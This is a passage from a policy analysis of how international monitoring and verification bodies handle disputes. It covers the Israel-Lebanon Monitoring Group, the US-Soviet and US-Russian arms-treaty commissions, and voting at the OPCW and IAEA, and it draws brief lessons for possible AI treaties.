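The outside chairs contributed more through their ties to the parties than through neutrality. The United States was close to Israel and had written it the private letter, while France's presence made the Lebanese and Syrians more comfortable. Neither chair had a casting vote, but they could call a meeting without waiting for the enemies to agree on one, and they could keep the delegations talking. Syria was an even more useful member because it dominated Lebanon and backed Hezbollah. Frey cites Israeli press reports that the head of the Israeli delegation, Brigadier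 General David Tzur, had been in contact with his Syrian counterpart for almost a year. Syria and Lebanon denied any dialogue.

The best evidence for the parties' interest in limiting the war comes from August 1997, when the fighting escalated sharply and Hezbollah fired more than 100 rockets into northern Israel. The group's statements became sharper, and it issued more condemnations than ever before. If the members had simply protected their own side, the statements should have become vaguer as the accusations became more serious. Tzur believed that some of the incidents the group handled would have led to escalation before 1996. Nasrallah, despite his doubts about unanimity, said that Hezbollah would not "jump the gun" while it was betting on the Understanding.

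The Monitoring Group could reach unanimous findings because its narrow rules and careful wording meant that a finding did the accused government little harm, while the collapse of the arrangement might have brought back the bombardment of April 1996. The rules and wording would probably have achieved little if either side had wanted a wider war.

### The case against the group

Violence against civilians continued, and a pro-Hezbollah member of the Lebanese parliament complained that the group's statements "do not remedy anything". Governments have less reason to prevent such violence if they can apologise after each incident. In another case reported by JTA, Israel apologised for killing seven Lebanese civilians, Hezbollah responded with rockets that wounded about 16 Israelis, and the monitoring group blamed both sides.

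Frey concludes that the group reduced violence against civilians, but his figures support this only for Israelis. Hezbollah fired rockets into Israel on 24 days in the first four months of 1996 and on nine days in the following sixteen months. The rate dropped sharply even without the 16 days during Grapes of Wrath. Excluding that operation, Lebanese civilian casualties rose from 31 in 1996 to 123 in the first eight months of 1997. The shelling of Sidon, in which Lebanon counted six dead and 42 wounded, presumably accounts for much of the increase. Total Lebanese civilian casualties fell only because the 1996 figure, more than 640, includes Grapes of Wrath.

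Whether the group failed depends on what would have happened without it. Its defenders argue that it prevented another Grapes of Wrath, and a single operation on that scale would have caused more casualties than all the rest in Frey's table combined. Nasrallah, who had no reason to flatter a body that included Israel, agreed that the Understanding had curbed attacks on civilians. The Understanding and fear of another escalation may have done more to curb them than the group's statements did, but the casualty figures cannot separate these effects.

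The British government viewed the group favourably. In May 1999 a member of the House of Lords asked what the group had achieved, which violations it had identified and who was responsible for each. The government replied that the group had reduced tension "on numerous occasions", but that listing the violations would cost too much (UK Parliament, 1999).

### The end of the group

The last meeting in the State Department's list of documents on Lebanon took place on 10 February 2000. Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon that May. Crisis Group's *Old Games, New Rules* says the withdrawal ended both the group and its rules, and that nothing replaced them. The dates suggest that the group had stopped working about three months earlier, while Israeli troops were still in the security zone. A much later ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah created another five-party body, which also met at Naqoura.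 Naharnet's *Ceasefire panel says army is 'the only institution'* again lists the United States, France, Israel and Lebanon as members, with the UN peacekeeping force in place of Syria.

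## American and Russian arms treaties, where each side judges for itself

In December 1972, five weeks before the Paris Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission. Like Vietnam's Two-Party JMC, it had two members, either of whom could block a decision, and no outsider to break a tie. The two governments still used it for years to sort out complaints about nuclear weapons. This worked because neither relied on the commission to decide whether the other was cheating.

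### Three commissions that issued no findings

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted each side's defences against long-range missiles. Each side was to monitor the other with its own "national technical means" (satellites, sensors and other intelligence) rather than through inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or obstruct it by deliberate concealment. To handle disputes, the treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where the parties would "consider questions concerning compliance" and ambiguous situations.

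The SCC worked by consensus, and the treaty gave it no procedure for declaring a violation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission also could not impose sanctions. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required it to meet at least twice a year and whenever either side's commissioner asked, so on paper neither side could keep it from meeting.

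The accused government could therefore block very little. It could not keep a complaint off the agenda or refuse satellite overflights. On its own, the accuser established the facts, named the responsible party and chose a response. The accused could block only a joint remedy, by withholding its agreement.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the transcript of a secret hearing at which Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, described how Washington judged Soviet compliance. Intelligence agencies reported what the Soviets were doing, and policymakers decided whether it was a violation. The president chose which cases to take to Geneva, where the commissioner tried to raise them without revealing how the Americans had learned of them.

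By then the United States had raised eight issues about the ABM Treaty and its companion agreement on offensive missiles. One was whether the Soviets had tested an air-defence radar in a way that made it part of a missile defence. The Soviets had raised five issues. Graybeal thought only one was legitimate, the complaint that the Americans had put shelters over some of their missile silos, which satellites needed to see clearly. American officials later reported that every Soviet activity they had questioned had either stopped or, once they had more information, no longer worried them. This is the Americans' account of their own success, but the Soviets also kept bringing complaints, which suggests that they found the commission useful too.

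Both commissioners credited privacy for much of this. They could discuss an odd-looking radar without outsiders concluding that the agreements were collapsing. The SCC's rules allowed publication of its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. But Graybeal told the senators that the negotiators had made clear that the commission had no "veto power" over either government. Washington could still publish if it decided that this was in its interest, though it had not yet tried.

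The two sides did need each other's consent to write common rules, such as the procedures for dismantling surplus weapons that they agreed on in the SCC in 1974. Neither side could add to a treaty by interpreting it alone. Graybeal warned that a limit stated only by the United States did not bind the Soviet Union, and gave the large Soviet SS-19 missile as an example.

Later treaties kept the two-member design and gave each side more evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The parties exchanged data on their missiles and inspected each other's sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota as up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to ten. Each side could also keep a permanent watch outside one missile plant in the other's country. A Special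 Verification Commission handled disputes. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) quotes the rule that the parties "shall meet" there if either asks.

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Much of the commission's work was technical. In February 2012, for example, the two sides signed an agreement in Geneva on demonstrating how to read recordings of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Under the agreement, any questions left over from a demonstration went back to the commission (U.S. Department of Defense, 2012).

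| Commission | Main treaty | Party-on-party inspections | How the treaty ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty, 1972 | None | American withdrawal, 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty, 1987 | 1988 to 2001 | American withdrawal, 2019 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | 2011 to 2020 | Expired, 2026 |

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

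A radar that warns of incoming missiles can also help to shoot them down if it stands deep inside a country. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". In July 1983 an American satellite found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was ten storeys tall and work on it had begun several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It faced north-east across Soviet territory, towards a border almost 3,000 miles away.

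The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart in the SCC that the radar broke the treaty. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American analysts judged that it could not track space launches and rejected the Soviet explanation in a classified report, which The Washington Times described in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In January 1984 the United States publicly declared a violation. It did not need Soviet agreement, and the SCC had no vote in which Moscow could have blocked the declaration.

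The Soviet government knew that the Americans were right about the radar. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) wrote that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. He also noted that Soviet representatives had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking. More evidence would not have settled the dispute, because both governments already knew what the radar was.

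The Soviets stopped construction in October 1987 and began to bargain. At first they wanted the United States to dismantle its radars in Greenland and England in return. In July 1988 they dropped that demand and offered to dismantle Krasnoyarsk if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. They still denied that they had violated the treaty.

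The Americans would not make concessions in return for compliance with an existing treaty. Under draft instructions for the treaty's review that summer, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, the delegation was to seek the radar's removal, avoid negotiating over the disputes, and state the violations unilaterally. During the review, a Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. He mentioned a Kremlin faction that strongly opposed destroying it, according to the Office of the Historian. The American delegation insisted that the radar come down. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Pentagon was leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses".

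In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the American secretary of state that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar. The Soviets had put it there because the site was convenient and cheaper, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog. The next month he publicly called it "an open violation" and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". Dismantling began in 1990, seven years after the satellite found the radar.

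American leverage probably did more than anything said in the SCC. The United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was removed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* recounts, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty. But Gorbachev was also admitting other Soviet misdeeds in those years, and his predecessors might have resisted the same pressure for longer. The accusation was also hard to dismiss as propaganda because, according to Arms Control Wonk, prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, agreed that the Soviets were in the wrong.

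The consensus rule did little harm in this case. A neutral member, had there been one, could have joined the Americans in a formal finding in 1984, which might have embarrassed Moscow sooner. But the outcome would still have depended on whether the Soviets wanted something else enough to give up a nearly finished radar.

### The 9M729 missile

The second dispute began with much more ambiguous evidence. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range but allowed missiles of the same range to be launched from ships and aircraft. The parties could also test these sea- and air-launched missiles on land, from a fixed launcher built only for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how American officials interpreted the evidence on a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729.

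According to Daniel Coats, then the director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty permitted the long flights if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and the short flights were within the limit. Together, the flights gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly a forbidden distance, but American analysts had to establish that both series used the same missile to show this.

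The tests began in 2008, but the Obama administration did not publicly accuse Russia of a violation until July 2014. It had briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013. Some members of Congress suspected that the administration had delayed to protect its other arms-control plans. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible, said that the Americans had not known until late in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Inspectors could not help, because their visits had ended in 2001 and the treaty had never let them look anywhere they liked.

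Russia denied the charge and complained that it had seen no details. The Americans had reason to be vague, since details could reveal how they had followed the tests. They later said they had given Moscow the test coordinates and the names of the companies that built the missile. In late 2017 they released its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but maintained that it flew less than 480 kilometres.

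Russia made three accusations of its own, about American target missiles, armed drones, and missile-defence launchers in Romania. The launchers resembled those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The Pentagon reviewed the American programmes and found that they complied. Each government thus judged its own weapons as well as its rival's.

The Special Verification Commission had not met since 2000. Washington called a meeting in October 2016, which Moscow had to attend. The parties met in Geneva for two days that November. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union, also attended. Each side evidently repeated its complaints, and the meeting made no progress. Russia appears to have deployed the missile the following month. A second meeting, in December 2017, did not settle the matter either.

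Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, blame the treaty's collapse "in no small part" on the parties' failure to make full use of the commission. They recommend raising concerns early and in private, before governments commit themselves publicly. They have a point about timing, because by November 2016 Russia had finished its main tests and was about to deploy. But the Americans had raised the matter privately for more than a year before publishing the accusation, and Russia denied it then too. Over Krasnoyarsk, they had gone to the SCC promptly and still waited six years for an admission. An earlier session would probably have helped only if Moscow had been willing to give up the missile.

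In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the Americans would demonstrate that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel, which nobody can determine by looking at it. Measuring the fuel tank might have narrowed the argument, but at the display a week later, which the Americans and their NATO allies chose not to attend, Russia showed foreign officers only the canister.

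In December 2017 the United States had already announced research on an American equivalent and economic measures against those who had built the missile, and had promised to stop both if Russia complied. Russia did not comply, and on 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Both sides suspended the treaty, and it ended on 2 August.

The withdrawal ended the dispute, but Russia kept the missile and was no longer bound by the treaty. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, had warned Congress that Moscow might "welcome" such a decision. President Trump had another reason to leave, since China was not a party and could build missiles that the United States could not. The Russian violation alone may therefore not have been enough to end the treaty.

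The Soviet Union gave up the radar because it wanted the next treaty. But many analysts think Russia had been uncomfortable with the INF Treaty for years before the Americans accused it of a violation. Threatening to leave a treaty puts little pressure on a government that already wants to be rid of it.

### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The State Department counts 328 inspections by the two sides. Almost all took place in the nine years before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, so the two sides used nearly their whole quota for that period.

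Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of detection under the INF Treaty, the 1991 START treaty or its successor, New START. This is a good record, but it would not include a violation that nobody detected, and the 9M729 case shows that detection can take long enough for the violator to finish its tests.

The inspections never resumed after the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. That November it called off a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Cairo. Whatever the rules required, a party could evidently stop the commission from meeting by staying away, as the PRG had done with the joint teams in Vietnam. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia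 was violating the treaty by refusing the inspections and the meeting.

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month, although his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The United States did not need a vote to make its accusation or to respond, but neither step brought the inspectors back. American officials had to judge Russian warhead numbers with less evidence each year.

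The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties had used it in 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The two governments had not agreed to this when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In April Mayhew and colleagues reported that nothing had replaced it and that several nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals or raising their stated ceilings. The United States and Russia can still monitor each other by satellite, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972, but no treaty between them now limits their long-range weapons.

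### When a veto does little harm

Under these treaties, a veto in the commission rarely protected a violator, because the other side had its own evidence and could respond by refusing a new treaty, building a weapon it had agreed not to build, or withholding data. The United States did not need a finding from the SCC in 1984, just as it had not needed one from the JMC when it halted its withdrawal from Vietnam. The Canadians on the ICCS, however, depended on the parties for access and had little to withhold in response to a violation.

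The commissions were also easier to use because each side judged for itself, separately from any collective finding. A Soviet delegate could explain a strange radar without risking a verdict, or his government could quietly stop the activity. In the ICCS, by contrast, agreeing to investigate could lead to an official report against an ally.

The arrangement depends on each side being able to see enough for itself. A radar ten storeys high is visible from orbit, but even that went unnoticed for several years. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Governments that copied this design for AI would therefore rely much more on inspections, which a party can stop, as Russia did in 2022.

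Other countries are in a weaker position, because they have to decide which of two rivals to believe. The United States began briefing its NATO allies on the Russian missile in January 2014. In October 2018, the alliance's secretary general still called a violation only "the most plausible assessment". The allies did not fully accept the American conclusion until that December, nearly five years after the first briefing, though they had seen some of the American intelligence. A government with no satellites and no ties to Washington had less evidence and might reasonably have suspected both sides. International inspectorates with their own staff can offer such governments a source of information that neither rival controls.

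A response to a violation can also harm the treaty more than it harms the violator. Withholding data leaves both sides less certain, and withdrawing releases the violator from the rule it broke. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. In 2019 the United States chose to leave the INF Treaty, and by March of that year the Pentagon was planning to test a new ground-launched cruise missile in August.

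## Chemical and nuclear inspectorates that decide by vote

Governments without spy satellites can learn about other countries' weapons from international inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna both employ such inspectors, and the IAEA is the usual model for an "IAEA for AI". At both agencies, professional staff collect the facts, member governments vote on them, and no single member can block a finding. But both depend on the UN Security Council for sanctions that bind every country, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each hold a veto there.

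### An inspection that goes ahead unless the members stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can stop the inspection if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members and within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the member requesting the inspection nor the member to be inspected may vote.

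Suppose that Arden, from the invented case of the shelled market, suspects that a pesticide plant in Brell is making nerve agent. Arden sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and gives Brell at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Stopping the inspection takes 31 Council votes. If neither country sits on the Council, any eleven members can let the inspection proceed by voting for it or not voting. If both sit on it, only 39 members can vote, and nine are enough. A member that opposes the inspection has to find thirty others within half a day, whereas two delegates in the ICCS could prevent an investigation by withholding their agreement.

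Brell must let the inspectors see enough to settle the question, but it may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. An annex gives Brell up to 108 hours after the team lands to open the site, which is a long time in which to remove evidence. The team's report must cover the facts and how far Brell cooperated, and the Director-General sends it to every member state, so nobody can withhold it. The Council then considers whether Brell broke the Convention, a decision that takes a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. It also considers whether Arden abused its right to ask, and may make Arden pay some of the cost. This review gives a falsely accused state some protection without letting it keep the inspectors out.

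No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, although the members told the staff in 2003, and again in 2008, to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). There are several likely reasons. The Convention urges governments to seek an explanation first, and gives the government being questioned ten days to answer. An accuser must also hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources, a problem the Americans had with the Russian missile. And if the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could cite their report for years, even if it had moved the evidence before they arrived. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but deterrence is hard to observe. Drafters who copy the reversed default would be adopting a rule that has never been tested against a determined government.

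The default also helps only after a government has made a request. The OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation" themselves, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025). Three months before that statement, Ukraine had called for an investigation into alleged Russian use of chemical weapons. According to a Reuters report in CBW Magazine (2025), the Director-General promised closer monitoring along the front line and invited Ukraine to discuss its proposal with the other members, because a majority of them might have to support it. Ukraine wanted a team like one the OPCW had created for Syria, and no rule required the OPCW to create one on request.

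### The IAEA's staff report and its Board votes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA "safeguards", the checks that show whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* says that when a country breaks these rules, inspectors should report the problem through the Deputy Director General to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board then makes a formal finding of non-compliance and must report the case to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board had dealt with six cases of non-compliance by 2022 (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2022).

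The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires only a majority of the members "present and voting" for a finding. Abstentions do not count, so a government can abstain if it wants neither to condemn the accused nor to protect it. Inspectors, not the governors who vote, collect the evidence. A Polish officer on the ICCS could make a team invalid by refusing to join it, whereas the IAEA inspectors' measurements will still be in the Director General's report if a governor in Vienna votes against a resolution.

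The Board has followed this procedure twice with Iran, both times making the finding first and reporting it to the Security Council later.

| Board vote on Iran | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
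| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Under unanimity, or under consensus if the opponents had objected, none of the four resolutions would have passed.

### The report of February 2006

The first finding came more than two years after the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran was conducting secret nuclear activities. The Board then waited over four months to report it to the Security Council. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains the delay as a chance for Iran to choose diplomacy. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* recounts that the United States and the Europeans also needed time to win over Russia and China. They already had a majority on the Board, but a report that Russia or China opposed would have achieved little in the Security Council.

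In January 2006 Iran resumed work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 30 January Russia and China agreed to support reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, on condition that the Council took no action until after the Board's March meeting. The Board passed the resolution on 4 February. Only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against it, and the supporters included Brazil, Egypt, India and Sri Lanka, according to Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006). Those four countries' support would have made it hard to dismiss the majority as a Western bloc.

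Iran had warned two days earlier that a report would end its "voluntary measures and extra cooperation". It then stopped applying an additional protocol, signed but never ratified, that allowed inspectors to visit places Iran had not declared. On 11 February it began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge, and by 12 February the IAEA had removed, at Iran's insistence, the seals and cameras that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. Kerr's chronology leaves little doubt that the inspectors lost some of their access because of the vote, but they lost only what Iran had been giving them voluntarily. Access that a government has promised in a binding agreement is evidently harder to withdraw in a dispute over a vote.

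The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the agency, and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. A nuclear deal suspended those sanctions in 2015.

### The finding of June 2025

The second finding concerned places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, where inspectors had found man-made uranium particles. The agency's staff concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had belonged to an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran answered that it had declared everything it was required to. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over these sites amounted to non-compliance. It added that the agency could not verify that Iran had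 diverted no material to weapons. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, and it put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

The resolution passed on 12 June with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). That was just over half of the Board, and the resolution would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 35 members. Iran replied at once that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. UN Geneva's report of the vote mentioned rumours of an impending Israeli attack, so the finding probably did not cause the bombing. Still, any government that fears findings could be used as a pretext for war will remember how closely the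 bombing followed the vote.

The old UN sanctions returned that September through another reversed default. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, a complaint by a participant would restore the sanctions after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, although both deny that the return was valid. The drafters could make the veto favour enforcement only because Russia and China had agreed to the clause ten years earlier, when relations were better.

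### Naming the culprit in Syria

OPCW fact-finders concluded early in Syria's civil war that someone was using chlorine as a weapon, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify the users of chemical weapons. It blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the militant group Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent.

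The investigation's mandate lapsed each year unless the Council renewed it. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, vetoed renewal in October 2017 and twice more in November, and the investigation closed. Russia first argued that the Council should wait for the report on Khan Shaykhun, due within days. It then objected that the investigators had never visited the town, had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft allegedly flew, and had relied on evidence handled by the government's opponents. The investigators thought a visit too dangerous and considered their evidence sufficient. Russia's complaints about method were reasonable, and similar ones apply to the commission team that inspected two helicopter wrecks in Vietnam under the PRG's guidance. But the last of the three vetoes blocked a thirty-day extension meant to allow talks about the investigators'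 methods, which suggests that Russia was not seeking a better investigation.

The veto removed the fourth of the six steps from complaint to response, which was naming the responsible party. The fact-finders continued their work, and supporters of a new investigation turned to the conference of all the OPCW's members, where Russia had only one vote among many. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference must first seek consensus, and its chairman postpones any vote for 24 hours to allow time for it. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, 11 votes more than the 71 required.

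Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the majority was adding a power the Convention did not contain. On that view the members needed an amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat, so the legal dispute was also about whether Russia had a veto. The Convention gives the conference broad authority to promote compliance, which favours the majority's reading. But a government that joined in the 1990s could still fairly object that it had agreed to inspections, not to investigations that assign blame.

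The new Investigation and Identification Team found that Syrian government forces and Islamic State had both used chemical weapons, as CBW Magazine's report notes. Syria refused to deal with the team, which had to work largely without access to government-held areas, much as its predecessor had at Khan Shaykhun. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but the government still did not comply. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, reports that the situation changed significantly only in 2025, after a new government had promised full cooperation. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Majority voting had produced accurate findings years earlier, but the bombs were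 found only after the old government fell.

### A panel that lapsed and sanctions that did not

From 2009 a UN panel of experts reported on how North Korea evaded the sanctions on its nuclear and missile programmes. In March 2024 thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to renew the panel, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

Russia argued that the panel recycled biased material from Western governments, and that sanctions without an end date should be reviewed regularly. The second argument has some merit, since circumstances change and one permanent member can keep a sanction in force indefinitely. But the veto left the sanctions in place and removed only the people who checked whether governments were applying them. Russia was also protecting itself, because the panel had been examining reports that Moscow was buying North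 Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. Russia therefore held a veto over its own investigators, as every party did in the JMCs.

The sanctions survived because they stay in force until the Council lifts them, which Russia cannot do alone, whereas the panel needed a new mandate every year. The Council's sanctions committee also still exists. It amended an entry on its list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). If an inspectorate's mandate expires unless it is renewed, anyone who can block the renewal can shut the inspectorate down, even if nobody can veto its findings.

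Eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024, according to their *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). They are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team has no UN mandate. It relies on public sources and its members' own information, which presumably includes intelligence.

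MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, in at least 17 countries, and earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025. UN members should have sent all such workers home by 2019. Most are in China, and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, where some build military drones. The upper estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the precision of the figures means little. Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, which the Canadians at Can Tho never did for the PRG.

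A panel with Russian and Chinese experts probably could not have agreed on so blunt a report about Russia and China. But the accused can more easily reject a report by the United States and ten of its allies, as North Korea did. It called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026). Friendly governments do use the findings. In October the eleven countries and the European Union cited them in a statement that also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, as The Korea Times (2026) reported.

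The loss of the UN panel may have made evasion easier. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a report in which a human rights group in Seoul says North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have recovered, helped by shipping through China and Russia. The timing fits this explanation, but the panel had documented evasion for years without ending it, and Russia and China had grown less willing to enforce the sanctions in any case.

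### Iran since the strikes

Majority voting has also had drawbacks, and Iran is the main example. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran later agreed with the agency on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume, then cancelled the agreement that November when the Board passed a resolution urging it to comply. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board demanded access but did not yet report Iran, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Ynetnews, 2026).

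On 9 September the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, on a proposal by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, diplomats told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia and China had both voted to report Iran to the Council twenty years earlier. At the Security Council in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

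Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" that had damaged confidence in the agency's impartiality. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, objected that it demanded inspections without mentioning the attacks that had made them impossible. He denied any non-compliance and disputed that the vote reflected an international consensus, according to bne IntelliNews. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the report had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

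Parts of this are persuasive. Twelve of the 35 members did not vote for the resolution. It is also odd for the resolution to demand access to a bombed site without mentioning who bombed it, especially when one of its four sponsors carried out some of the strikes and the other three are that sponsor's allies.

The legal objection is weaker. The non-compliance that the Board reported was the failure to explain the old uranium traces. That failure predates the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), so the attacks cannot have caused it. The Statute also obliges the Board to report such a finding. The sponsors held the report back for fifteen months for political reasons, but that does not make it inaccurate. Russia and China were no less political. Their relations with the West had become much worse since 2006, while the inspectors had not become less thorough.

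Meanwhile, the inspectors are no longer checking the material that matters most. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency should check such a stockpile every month but has not seen this one since June 2025 (Newsday, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

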